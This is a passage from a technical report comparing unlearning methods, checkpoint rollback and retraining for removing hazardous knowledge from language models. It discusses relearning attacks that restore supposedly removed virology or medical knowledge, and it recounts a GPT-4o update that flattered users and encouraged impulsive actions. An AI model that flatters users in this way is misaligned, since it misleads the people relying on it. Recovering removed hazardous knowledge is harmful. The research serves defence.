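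The same thing would probably happen with virology, where a model can learn one method from many sources. If the forget set included all of those sources, the forget vector would include a lot of ordinary biology, and subtracting it would damage the model's knowledge of that biology. None of the experiments used WMDP or any other test of hazardous knowledge.

Rezaei and colleagues also did not run a relearning test, so it is unknown how quickly the forgotten material would return. Other methods have done badly on such tests. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) used NPO to lower a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio to 26%, about chance. Three passes of fine-tuning on samples from the forget set raised it to 51%. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a Llama-3.1-8B model unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points on the biology and cyber questions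 after modest retraining. Some methods seemed to resist relearning only because they had already wrecked the model's general behaviour.

Model State Arithmetic might do better because it is meant to reverse the original change rather than add a new one that hides the knowledge. TOFU would suit Deeb and Roger's held-out-fact test, since facts about one invented author can't be inferred from facts about another. Researchers could fine-tune the unlearned model on facts about half of the authors it was meant to forget and test it on the other half, with the retrained model as a control.

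*CATA* (2026) warns that when a developer receives successive deletion requests, task vectors from different forget sets can conflict. It studies this problem in models that handle both images and text. Its method stores earlier vectors and combines them with each new one in a way that limits the conflict. Rezaei and colleagues tested only one request at a time.

### Finding the forget component without training on it

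Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, also subtract a vector from the final weights but do not fine-tune any model on the forget set to get it. They start from the whole change between an earlier checkpoint and the final model, τ_m, and look for the part of it that affects the forget set, τ_F. To do this, they run the final model on the forget and retain sets and find the main directions of the activations that enter each layer. They then choose τ_F for each layer to minimize

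‖(τ_m − τ_F) P_F‖² + λ · ‖τ_F P_R‖² + γ · ‖τ_F‖²

P_F picks out the main directions of the forget set's activations, and P_R does the same for the retain set. The first term is small if the change that remains after the subtraction has little effect on the forget set. The second is small if the subtracted part has little effect on the retain set. The third keeps the subtracted part from growing too large, and the constants λ and γ set the balance among the three terms.

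The solution takes a fraction 1 / (1 + γ + λσ²) of the change along each direction, where σ is the direction's overlap with the retain set, from 0 to 1. With λ = 10 and γ = 0, the method takes all of the change along a direction that only the forget set uses, 29% along one with an overlap of 0.5, and 9% along one that the two sets fully share. Model State Arithmetic protects shared directions only through what the retain vector puts back.

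Most of the tests were on image classifiers. Tang and colleagues scored each method by how closely its accuracy matched a retrained model's, with 1 for a perfect match. When a pretrained classifier was made to forget a group of related classes, the best version of UNMERGE averaged 0.985, compared with 0.858 for subtracting a task vector trained on the forget set. They attribute the gap to overlap between that task vector and directions needed for the retain set. They did not compare UNMERGE with Model State Arithmetic.

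Tang and colleagues also ran a small trial on TOFU with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. UNMERGE reached a forget quality of 0.13, slightly above RMU's 0.09 and far above NPO's, with about the same general ability as RMU. The edit took one 43-second pass through the data, while the other methods trained for 70 to 290 seconds. But this was a single run, and they used the retrained model to help tune UNMERGE while leaving the other methods at default settings. They also had to multiply τ_F by 64 before subtracting it. They acknowledge that an edit this large extrapolates well beyond the change that training made, so in this trial UNMERGE was not really subtracting what the model had learned.

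In one image experiment, UNMERGE worked almost as well without the earlier checkpoint. Three versions of the method scored between 0.94 and 0.99 with the true starting checkpoint, and between 0.94 and 0.96 when Tang and colleagues replaced it with zeros and adjusted the scale of the subtraction. With a checkpoint from a different pretraining run, the scores fell to between 0.06 and 0.47, because τ_m then included all the differences between two unrelated runs.

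UNMERGE also suits a different purpose from Model State Arithmetic, because it removes what the examples in the forget set have in common. It can therefore target a subject but not particular documents. When Tang and colleagues used it to make a classifier forget half of its training images of trees, accuracy fell to 72% on both that half and the other half. The retrained model scored 71% on the forgotten half but kept 99.9% on the other. Forgetting both halves could be an advantage for hazardous biology, where the aim is to remove the subject. But even when the target was a whole class, a linear probe could recover the forgotten class from the activations after every approximate method Tang and colleagues tested, including their own.

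## Can an early checkpoint's activations be the target for unlearning?

Forgotten material can stay readable in a model's activations after unlearning, so a developer might choose to train on the activations directly. EleutherAI proposes a method for this, Checkpoint Activation Transfer, which trains the final model until its activations on the forget set resemble those of an early checkpoint. EleutherAI's documentation describes the method in a few sentences but gives no results, and no paper or post seems to report any. For now, we can judge its effectiveness only from the mathematics and from experiments on related methods.

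### Why outputs may be the wrong target

Many unlearning methods train the model to predict badly on the forget set, for example by making its predictions close to uniform. EleutherAI points out that training can achieve this by changing only the last few layers. Earlier layers may then keep knowledge in their weights that the later layers no longer use, and an attacker can recover that knowledge by repairing the later layers.

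Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model can match the outputs of one that never learned a language and still relearn that language much faster. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same output probabilities as the English-only one in both languages, until the two matched almost perfectly. When they fine-tuned both on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model recovered its Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, was about as slow as the English-only one. The speed of relearning therefore depended on the weights the imitating model started from. They found the same effect with multiplication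 and division.

*Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) supports using activations as a target more directly. To isolate what the activations of unlearned models encode, it froze the models' inner layers and trained a new output layer on top. Models could pass the standard unlearning tests even when their features differed from a retrained model's, and the size of the difference predicted relearning. However, the comparison was with a retrained model, and an early checkpoint is only a substitute for one.

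### Two squared errors and a retain term

The method starts by choosing the latest checkpoint that scores near random on the forget subject. Let a_E(x) be this checkpoint's activations at some layer on text x, and a_F(x) the final model's activations at the same layer before unlearning. The two may represent the same feature along different directions, so the developer fits an affine map, which multiplies the early activations by a matrix W and adds a constant vector b. Fitting chooses W and b to minimize

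map error = Σ ‖W · a_E(x) + b − a_F(x)‖²

The map then stays fixed while the developer trains the final model. If a(x) is the activations of the model as it changes, the loss on the forget set is

forget loss = Σ ‖a(x) − (W · a_E(x) + b)‖²

Something also has to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. EleutherAI does not specify the retain term for this method, but a natural choice keeps the activations on the retain set where they were:

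total loss = forget loss + λ · Σ ‖a(x) − a_F(x)‖²

where the sum runs over the retain set and λ sets its weight.

Suppose each model has a single activation. On three pieces of ordinary text, the activation is 1, 2 and 3 in the early checkpoint and 3, 5 and 7 in the final model. The map 2a + 1, where a is the early checkpoint's activation, fits these pairs exactly. On a passage from the forget set, the early checkpoint's activation is 1.5, which maps to a target of 4. The final model's activation is 6, so the forget loss starts at (6 − 4)² = 4. The loss falls to 1 when training moves the activation to 5, and to 0 when the activation reaches 4.

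Now suppose an ordinary biology passage from the retain set also gives 6. If the model can't distinguish the two passages, it has to use one value for both, and the total loss is lowest at (4 + 6λ) / (1 + λ). That is 5 when λ is 1 and 5.5 when λ is 3, so the model partly forgets both passages. If it can distinguish them, it can satisfy both terms by detecting forget text and subtracting 2 there, which would be easy to undo. EleutherAI describes the same danger in circuit breaking, a method that pushes activations on forget text to be at right angles to other activations. A network might do this with one transformation in its first layer, and an attacker would only have to learn the inverse.

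### Which text to fit the map on

The choice of fitting text could determine whether the method has any effect. Suppose the developer fits the map on the forget set, where the early checkpoint gives 1.5 and 2.5 and the final model gives 6 and 9. The map is now 3a + 1.5, which sends 1.5 to 6 and 2.5 to 9. These targets are the final model's own values, so the forget loss starts at zero and training changes nothing.

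A real layer has many more activations, but its map is also much more flexible. The 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues trained have the same architecture as the second-largest Pythia model, with 4,096 activations per layer, so W has about 16.8 million entries. The map predicts each of the 4,096 values using 4,097 adjustable numbers, which is generally enough to fit 4,097 tokens perfectly, but that is only a few pages of text. With much more forget text, the fit would no longer be perfect, but the map could still learn to add the final model's typical response to virology whenever the early checkpoint's activations indicate that topic. The target would then include knowledge that the early checkpoint never had.

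Ordinary web text doesn't fully solve the problem, because some of it is about biology. For example, adding the pair (1.5, 6) to the three ordinary pairs changes the best map to about 1.66a + 2.14, which raises the target from 4 to 4.6. A developer could screen the fitting text with a blocklist like the one O'Brien and colleagues used. But if the screening removes all biology, the fitting text won't constrain how the map treats features that are active only in biology, and its output on the forget set could be almost arbitrary. Including harmless biology in the fitting text seems the best compromise.

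The developer should also measure the map's error on ordinary text it was not fitted on. If the typical error there is 3, a gap of 2 on the forget set is no evidence of hazardous knowledge, and training to close that gap would mostly train the model to reproduce the map's errors.

### Affine maps and SVCCA

An affine map fitted by least squares replaces whatever it can't predict with an average. Suppose the final model has a feature that is +1 for one family of enzymes and −1 for another, both equally common, and the early checkpoint can't distinguish them at all. The map gives 0 for both. This averaging removes later knowledge from the target, but it removes every distinction the model learned after the checkpoint, including harmless ones.

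EleutherAI also experiments with a map based on SVCCA, which discards the directions with the least variance before matching the rest. This leaves fewer numbers to fit, so the map is less likely to overfit a small sample of text. However, a rare subject may depend mainly on the discarded directions. In that case, a target that keeps the final model's values along those directions would preserve the hazardous knowledge, while one that sets them to their average would also remove everything else that depends on those directions.

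Both kinds of map are linear apart from the constant, so they can correct a rotation or a change of scale but not a feature that the model has begun to compute differently. A map that fits well overall can still lose a feature. He and colleagues found that the best rotation between two Pythia checkpoints lost the distinction between singular and plural.

### Which layers to match

A loss on the activations of layer 10 changes only the weights up to layer 10, because later layers have no effect on those activations, so any knowledge stored in the later layers would remain. A loss on the last layer's activations alone can change the weights in every layer, but training could satisfy it by changing only the last few layers, which the method is supposed to avoid.

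Matching many layers is therefore safer. For circuit breaking, O'Brien and colleagues trained small added matrices at layers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. *TULIP* (2026), another unlearning method, picks the layers separately for each input. In Checkpoint Activation Transfer, each matched layer needs its own map. The developer also has to balance the layers, because activations tend to be larger in later layers, which would dominate the squared error without some rescaling. For example, a gap of 20 adds 400 to the squared error, while a gap of 2 adds 4.

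Even if the model's activations matched the early checkpoint's perfectly at every layer, its weights could still contain the knowledge. Suppose layer 20's weights connect a virus with the reagent needed to grow it, and a feature for that virus in layer 19 activates the connection. If training suppresses that feature, information about the reagent also disappears from layer 20's activations, although layer 20's weights haven't changed. Fine-tuning that restores the feature would bring the information back. EleutherAI criticizes output training because a layer can keep knowledge that nothing extracts. That criticism also applies, in a weaker form, to EleutherAI's own method.

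*Representation Unlearning* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a map that alters the activations of the second-to-last layer, on the grounds that activations have far fewer dimensions than weights and are easier to work with. This may suit a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but anyone with a copy of the model could remove the map.

### What the early checkpoint lacks and what it may still hold

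The rule for choosing the checkpoint has no numerical threshold, and scores go up and down between checkpoints. Suppose five successive checkpoints score 25%, 26%, 31%, 27% and 34% on the 868 harder WMDP-Bio questions, and the developer accepts anything up to 28%. The fourth is the latest checkpoint that qualifies. But the third scored about four standard errors above chance, so the model had probably learned some of the answers before the chosen checkpoint. Taking the last checkpoint before the first clear rise would be more cautious.

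Matching an early checkpoint's activations may also pass on more information than the checkpoint's score suggests. In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation from Model Checkpoints*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that a checkpoint from the middle of training was often a better teacher for a smaller network than the fully trained model, despite much lower accuracy. They attribute this partly to the intermediate model's features, which can contain more information about the input. A checkpoint that answers at chance could likewise have informative activations, and the method would copy them.

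The early checkpoint also lacks knowledge that the final model should keep. The retain term protects the final model's other knowledge and abilities only on retain text. On the forget set, the loss pulls the activations at every token toward the early checkpoint's, including tokens of ordinary English and harmless biology in the same documents. EleutherAI's code has several ways to select individual tokens for unlearning, which could limit this damage if the selection picked out the hazardous details.

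Early checkpoints' representations of a subject may also overlap with their representations of everything else. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models from scratch while regularly using gradient ascent to suppress medical knowledge. In models with up to 521 million parameters, suppression that began 60% of the way through training made medical knowledge harder to relearn than suppression from the start. They suggest that early in pretraining, the representations behind medical predictions may not yet be distinct from those behind other abilities. If that is right, an early checkpoint's activations on a virology paper would not be specific to virology, and training the final model toward them could make it less able to distinguish virology from ordinary biology. The explanation is untested, though, and selective suppression seemed to become effective earlier in training for larger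 models.

### Random activations as the target

RMU doesn't need an early checkpoint or a map. Lee and colleagues describe it as using one squared error to push the activations at chosen layers toward a random direction on forget text, and another to keep them close to the original on retain text. A random direction can't contain any leftover virology, whereas an early checkpoint's activations might. But it also doesn't resemble the activations of a model that doesn't know the subject, so the unlearned model tends to become incoherent when the subject comes up. If the map works, an early checkpoint's activations would at least be those of a model that can read the text.

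*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* found that RMU, with its random target, works mostly by filling the activations with "junk" when the model processes hazardous text. Removing the junk made the model mostly coherent again and recovered a significant part of the hazardous knowledge, but not all of it.

Glarou and Jaggi measured how much RMU adds to filtering in a model with about a billion parameters. They removed medical documents from the training data and either did nothing more, applied RMU after pretraining, or suppressed medical knowledge throughout pretraining. The middle column shows how much worse each model was than an unfiltered model at medical questions, measured by the loss on the right answer. The last column shows how much medical text it took to bring each model's loss on medical text down to the unfiltered model's.

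| | Extra loss on medical questions | Fine-tuning tokens to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

RMU damaged the model's medical answers the most, but 50,000 more tokens of fine-tuning made up for it. Suppression during pretraining did slightly less damage but took about 14 times as much fine-tuning to overcome. A large immediate drop in performance from Checkpoint Activation Transfer would therefore be poor evidence that it had removed any knowledge.

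### Activations on false text as the target

EleutherAI also describes Rewritten Activation Transfer, in which the developer rewrites the forget set to be inaccurate, records the model's activations on the false version, and trains the model to produce those activations on the true version. Both sets of activations can come from the same finished model, so the method needs no early checkpoint or map between models. It also avoids copying an early checkpoint's general weakness, since the false text can be as fluent and technical as the original.

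Training might barely affect the model's recall of a fact if the two versions of a sentence differ only at the end. In a language model of this kind, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Take the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and a false version that ends with "Sydney". The activations are identical up to and including the word "is", so the loss there is zero, yet the model predicts "Canberra" from those activations. Training would mainly change how the model processes text once it has read the name. Making the versions differ earlier in the sentence would help, but they may then have different numbers of tokens, and the developer would have to decide which tokens correspond.

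The finished model may also detect that the statement is false. Its activations would then contain the correct fact, or at least a sign that something is wrong, so the target would include part of what the developer wants to remove. An early checkpoint that hasn't learned the fact can't have this problem.

### Relearning tests

To test whether unlearning lasts, EleutherAI tunes an unlearning algorithm until it performs well, repeats the unlearning without the retain term, then fine-tunes the model on the forget subject and compares its progress with that of a filtered model. Removing the retain term tests whether unlearning is fragile only because the developer was also trying to preserve other abilities. Apparently that isn't the only reason, since EleutherAI found that the unlearned models were still not resistant to fine-tuning. The documentation doesn't name the algorithms in this analysis,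 so it is unclear whether Checkpoint Activation Transfer was one of them.

Fine-tuning may undo unlearning even without the forget set. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui and colleagues made image classifiers forget particular examples, which reduced accuracy on those examples to about 50%. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone brought it back to nearly 100% for a wide variety of unlearning methods, while a model retrained without those examples stayed at 50%. The distance between the original and unlearned weights helped predict how well a model resisted this recovery. Nothing in Checkpoint Activation Transfer makes the weights move far, and the retain term would tend to hold them near where they started.

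Even a perfect target would not guarantee slow relearning. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs a case in which the activations contain no information about the right answers, yet a single training step restores the ability. Such cases may be unusual in practice, but they mean researchers can't infer resistance to relearning from the activations alone.

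Lee and colleagues found a partial remedy that could be combined with any target. They first apply unlearning to a model, then shrink its weights and add random noise, and finally train the damaged model to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. In their language and arithmetic experiments, the strongest version resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining required. The method therefore loses much of the reduction in computation that made an early checkpoint attractive.

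A test of Checkpoint Activation Transfer would need a long relearning attack and good controls. An example command in EleutherAI's code fine-tunes on 512 examples in one pass, whereas O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with up to 300 million tokens. One control should take its target from a checkpoint saved after the model had learned the subject. If that version resisted relearning equally well, the method's success would not depend on the early checkpoint's ignorance of the subject.

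## What does it take to roll a model back and train it again?

Unlearning toward an old checkpoint's activations starts from the final model's weights, so some of the unwanted knowledge may survive. In rollback, the developer returns to a checkpoint saved before the model saw the unwanted data and repeats the later training without it. This gives the same distribution of models as retraining from the start, because a retraining run with the same data order would have passed through the same checkpoint. The earlier the unwanted data appeared, the more training the developer has to repeat.

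### The cost of going back

If a run covers N tokens and the checkpoint comes after c of them, the share of the training to repeat is

(N − c) ÷ N

Here is what this means for O'Brien and colleagues' run of 550 billion tokens, of which the last 50 billion were annealing.

| First unwanted data | Checkpoint to load | Tokens to repeat | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first batch | Starting weights | 550 billion | 100% |
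| Just after 100 billion tokens | 100 billion | 450 billion | 82% |
| Halfway through the run | 275 billion | 275 billion | 50% |
| At the start of annealing | 500 billion | 50 billion | 9% |
| Halfway through annealing | 525 billion | 25 billion | 5% |

The table assumes that a checkpoint was saved immediately before exposure. O'Brien and colleagues have 101 pretraining checkpoints, or about one every 5 billion tokens, so the last one before exposure would on average be 2.5 billion tokens too early. Repeating those tokens would add only about half a percent of the run. A developer who saved a checkpoint every 100 billion tokens would repeat an extra 50 billion on average.

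Rolling a model back to remove unwanted documents means retraining it from a checkpoint saved before the first of them appeared. When the training data is shuffled, the more documents there are to remove, the earlier the first one tends to appear. On average, removing one document means repeating half the run, while removing ten means repeating 91% and a hundred 99%. For a whole subject, there is usually no checkpoint from before the first relevant document.

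Going back to a pretraining checkpoint also throws away all post-training. For Ettinger and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, repeating post-training would take about nine days and cost roughly $440,000, even if the unwanted data appeared only at the end of the stage before it. A developer can reduce the cost per request by collecting deletion requests and rolling back once for all of them, but people then wait longer for their data to be removed.

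### SISA: training in a way that keeps rollback cheap

In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed organising all of training to accommodate later deletions, using a method called SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated").

1. The developer splits the data at random into S shards and trains a separate model on each. The models exchange no information during training.
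2. Each shard is divided into R slices. The model trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on until it has trained on all of them. The developer saves the weights before adding each slice.
3. To classify a new example, all S models vote, and the most common answer wins.
4. To delete a training example, the developer finds its shard and slice, loads the weights saved just before that slice, and repeats the rest of that one model's training without the example.

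SISA is exact because no part of the resulting system has trained on the deleted example. The affected model restarts from weights saved before it trained on the example and repeats the later training without it, while the other models never trained on it. SISA therefore doesn't require estimating how the example changed the weights.

Most of the saving comes from the shards. With 20 shards, one deletion affects only a twentieth of the data. Slicing helps less because every deletion repeats the later steps, which are the longest. With four slices, the steps train on one, two, three and four slices, for a total of ten. Deleting an example from the last slice means repeating four of those ten, while deleting one from the first means repeating all ten. The average is 7.5, and it never falls below two-thirds of the total, however many slices there are, so slicing speeds up retraining by at most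 1.5 times on average.

The advantage shrinks as requests accumulate. If K requests arrive together, N is the number of training examples and slicing is ignored, the expected number of examples to retrain on is

N · (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ) − K

With 20 shards and a large dataset, one deletion request requires retraining on 5% of the data, 20 requests on an average of 64%, and 60 requests, or three per shard, on an average of 95%. Consistent with this, Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stopped helping once there were more than about three requests per shard.

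The main experiments used 20 shards of 50 slices each. On a dataset of shopping records, the system handled eight deletions 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. On photographs of house numbers, it handled 18 deletions 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, it handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast. The share of photographs for which the right label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points, because each shard's model had too few examples of each class. Starting from models pretrained on other data reduced the loss of accuracy on complex tasks to about two points, but the guarantee then covers only the data in the shards, not what the starting model had learned.

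The method would suit a large language model badly. Twenty shards of 50 slices each require 1,000 saved states, which would take up 13.8 terabytes for models the size of O'Brien and colleagues' at two bytes per weight. All 20 models would also have to run for every answer, and each would have trained on only a twentieth of the text. Removing a subject such as biology would save no computation over full retraining, since every shard would contain some of it. Work on SISA continues, but one example, *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), applies it to convolutional image classifiers rather than language models.

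One of Bourtoule and colleagues' ideas does carry over to language models. If a developer can predict which data people are likely to withdraw, it can arrange the data so that those deletions require less retraining. For instance, if the licence for a news archive might end, the developer could put the archive in the annealing mix. Removing it would then mean repeating 9% of the run instead of most of it.

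### Rewind-to-Delete

SISA always returns to weights that have never been trained on the deleted example. *Rewind-to-Delete*, by Mu and Klabjan, returns to weights that the example has already influenced and hides the remaining influence with random noise.

1. Train for T steps of gradient descent and save the weights from K steps before the end.
2. Add Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to the final weights, and use this noisy model.
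3. When a deletion request arrives, load the saved weights and take K steps on the retained data alone.
4. Add Gaussian noise again and use the result.

The theorem assumes full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the entire dataset, so the saved checkpoint has already trained on the forget set T − K times. If K is a tenth of T, that is 90% of the final model's exposure. The guarantee relies on a limit to how far the forget set could have moved the weights, and on enough noise to cover that distance, so it does not require a checkpoint that has never trained on the forget set.

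The guarantee is a relaxed form of exact unlearning. For any set A of possible weights,

P(unlearned model in A) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in A) + δ

and the same holds with the two models swapped. The retrained model here also has noise added to it. If ε and δ are both zero, the distributions are identical. If ε is 0.1, no outcome can be more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than the other, apart from a small allowance δ.

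The proof assumes that the gradient on any single example is never longer than some constant G and changes by no more than L times the distance the weights move. It also requires a fixed step size η no larger than 1/L, with a tighter limit if the forget set is less than half of the data. The loss does not have to be convex, so it can have many separate low points, as the losses of neural networks do.

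With n training examples, of which m are to be forgotten, the standard deviation of the noise is

σ = 2mG · h(K) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) ÷ (Lnε)

h(K) = [(1 + ηLn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1] · (1 + ηL)^K

The bracketed part of h bounds how far the original run could have drifted from a retraining run by the checkpoint. The other part bounds how much further apart the two could move during the K repeated steps. If K equals T, h is zero and the method becomes full retraining without noise.

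Here is how the noise falls in a made-up case with T = 100, ηL = 0.01 and a very small forget set.

| Steps repeated | 0 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise relative to repeating none | 100% | 94% | 62% | 15% | 0% |

Repeating half of the training reduces the required noise by only 38%. With a strongly convex loss, the noise could fall much faster, because every run moves toward the same minimum. The required noise also grows exponentially with the length of training. In the same example with 1,000 steps instead of 100, the noise required before repeating any steps would be about 12,000 times as large. O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining took 119,209 steps, so the formula would give an impractically large amount of noise for a run like theirs. Language models also train on small batches with adaptive optimizers and changing learning rates, none of which the theorem covers.

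Mu and Klabjan tested the method on two small classifiers. One predicted whether a hospital stay would last longer than a week, and the other predicted gender from photographs of 100 celebrities. They deleted all the data for some patients or celebrities, 1% to 2% of the total. Training on the photographs took 4.57 hours, and unlearning took 0.91 hours when it repeated 19% of the steps.

*Rewind-to-Delete* also reports an attack that tries to identify the deleted photographs by comparing the original model's outputs with the unlearned model's. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.81 against a model retrained without noise and 0.68 to 0.77 against the paper's unlearned models. Most of that protection seems to come from the noise. Without it, the scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.85 and showed no clear trend as the number of repeated steps increased. The noise also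 lowered the classifier's score on new photographs, measured on the same kind of scale, from 0.98 to between 0.93 and 0.96.

These experiments used large batches instead of the full dataset and estimated G and L from samples, so the certificates are only approximate. Mu and Klabjan acknowledge that the models were reasonably accurate only at very high values of ε, where the guarantee means little in practice.

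### Shrink-and-heal unlearning

A method from November 2026 uses a partial rollback to find out what to unlearn, then discards the rolled-back model. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, start from a final model with weights θ₀ and a checkpoint θ_b from before the fine-tuning stage that introduced the forget set. They move the weights a fraction ρ of the way back to the checkpoint ("shrink") and then train briefly on the retain set ("heal"):

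Π(θ₀) = heal(θ₀ − ρ(θ₀ − θ_b))

Shrinking removes some of everything the model learned in fine-tuning. Healing restores what the model can learn from the retain set, so what stays missing should be what it could learn only from the forget set. In this made-up example, fine-tuning moved the weights along two directions, one that the retain set supports and one that only the forget set supports. The fraction ρ is one half.

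| | Retain-set direction | Forget-only direction |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint before fine-tuning | 0 | 0 |
| Final model | 4 | 2 |
| After shrinking | 2 | 1 |
| After healing | 4 | 1 |
| Final model plus twice the overall change | 4 | 0 |
| Retrained model | 4 | 0 |

Shrinking and healing went exactly half of the way from the final model to the retrained one, so doubling the change goes all the way. Luong and Chen's proposition states this in general. If θ_r is the retrained model, then

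Π(θ₀) = θ₀ + ρ(θ_r − θ₀)

The retrained model is also the only one that shrinking and healing leave unchanged, which gives the method a stopping point that gradient ascent lacks. The proposition holds if the model's outputs change linearly with its weights during fine-tuning and healing continues until the model fits the retain set completely. If ρ is 1, the procedure is an ordinary rollback.

Real models meet neither assumption, so Luong and Chen tested the procedure on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on TOFU's invented authors. After extrapolation, the procedure lowered the log probability of the forgotten answers by 1.9 nats per token, about 80% of the actual 2.45-nat gap between the final and retrained models. But it also raised the log probability of correct answers about authors the model had not been trained on by 0.96 nats.

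Because of these side effects, they extrapolate the predictions instead of the weights. They compare the healed model's token probabilities on the forget set with the current model's, enlarge the difference, and train the current model toward the result. A second loss term keeps the current model's predictions on the retain set from changing. They do this four times, shrinking and healing the model again each time.

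Across nine combinations of model and forget set on TOFU, the unlearned models differed from the retrained ones by an average of 0.019 on four measures of forgetting. NPO, the best of the eleven other methods, differed by 0.071. On the smallest model, training took 19 minutes, compared with 15 for NPO. Luong and Chen also fine-tuned the unlearned model on half of the forgotten authors and tested it on the other half. It stayed within 0.008 of a retrained model given the same fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning apparently did not bring back much hidden knowledge.

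The comparison has some weaknesses. The other methods ran at their default settings, while Luong and Chen chose their own method's training budget using one of the nine combinations. Each main result comes from a single run. The comparison also omits Model State Arithmetic, which subtracts the effect of training an old checkpoint on the forget set, although Luong and Chen call it the closest related approach. Healing mattered less than the theory suggests. In one setting, removing it changed the distance from the retrained model only from 0.016 to 0.015, although at twice the learning rate, removing it nearly doubled the distance, from 0.006 to 0.011.

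The results on news articles are more worrying for anyone who wants to remove knowledge.

| | Reciting the forgotten articles | Answering questions about them | Answering questions about retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.579 | 0.644 | 0.555 |
| Shrink-and-heal | 0.235 | 0.572 | 0.539 |
| Retrained model | 0.202 | 0.328 | 0.560 |

The method closed 91% of the gap to the retrained model in reciting the text but only 23% in answering questions about it. This might satisfy a publisher worried about copying, but it would be a failure if the articles described how to make a weapon.

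Luong and Chen say their method applies only to knowledge from an identifiable fine-tuning stage, because if a model learned something in pretraining, there may be no checkpoint without it. The method also needs the retain set, or a good sample of it, because healing treats anything the retain set doesn't support as something to forget.

### When developers have gone back

The best-known rollback of a language model was prompted by its behaviour rather than its knowledge. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives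 before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This was much simpler than rolling back a training run, because OpenAI switched to a finished model it had already been using and did not have to repeat any training first. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it was still testing new fixes and planned to refine its training techniques.

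The case also shows that a rollback can undo changes the developer wanted. OpenAI says the update was partly meant to make better use of user feedback and memory and to add fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company thinks several of them may have caused the problem in combination. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The rollback removed all the changes, including any that were harmless.

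OpenAI knew which version to go back to because the problem followed a specific release. Its tests would not have identified that version, because the automated evaluations and the trial with a small group of users had looked good, and no evaluation tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers, though, had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. A developer looking for the right checkpoint in the middle of a long training run would need a test that detects the problem.

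A case that did involve knowledge comes from Marin, a project that trains language models in the open. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how, during the cooldown (Marin's name for annealing), the developers found that the data was contaminated and that the shuffling method was making the loss shift. According to Marin's own account, the contamination was material from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which had come in with a cached bundle of data. The developers cleaned the data, replaced the shuffling method and ran the cooldown again, which produced the final model.

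Marin reports that the clean model did dramatically better on GSM8K and other tests of mathematics and code than the model from the first cooldown, even though leaked test questions normally inflate a score. The second cooldown also had a different mathematics mix and better shuffling, so we can't tell from the scores how much the contamination had mattered. We also can't conclude that the model was free of GSM8K problems before the cooldown, since the web text it had already trained on may have included some.

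Marin's *Tootsie 8B cooldown v1 ("monumental-jellyfish")* describes a smaller reversion, in which one run restarted from a slightly earlier checkpoint because of an operator's mistake, not unwanted data. That model's cooldown ran from 3.7 trillion to 4.8 trillion tokens, so repeating all of it would have meant redoing 23% of the training up to that point. Repeating a late stage can mean redoing a larger share of training than O'Brien and colleagues' 9%.

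No developer appears to have published a case of rolling a language model back to remove hazardous knowledge.

### Weights that others already have

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone in about a day because the model ran under its control. A developer who has released a model's weights can publish a corrected version, but people who downloaded the old one can keep using, copying and fine-tuning it. If the developer has published the whole series of checkpoints, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3, other people also have every checkpoint from after the exposure. Rolling back an open model can therefore keep hazardous knowledge from spreading only if the developer finds the problem before release.

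## How does an earlier checkpoint compare with a model that never saw the data?

Rolling a model back and retraining it produces a model that never saw the unwanted data, but this can cost almost as much as a full training run. A developer can avoid that cost by using the old checkpoint directly and hoping it has learned little enough of the unwanted material. Several groups have now trained models without data on a chosen subject, and these models show how a model ignorant of that subject behaves after full training.

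### Three references compared

| | Early checkpoint | Retrained or filtered model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to the target text | Some, unless the text came later | None, apart from what the filter missed | Full |
| Amount of training | Less than the final model | The same | The same, plus the unlearning |
| General ability | Lower | About the same | Usually a little lower |
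| Relation to the final weights | The final weights developed from it | A separate run | Starts from the final weights |
| Cost | Storage | A full training run | A short training run |

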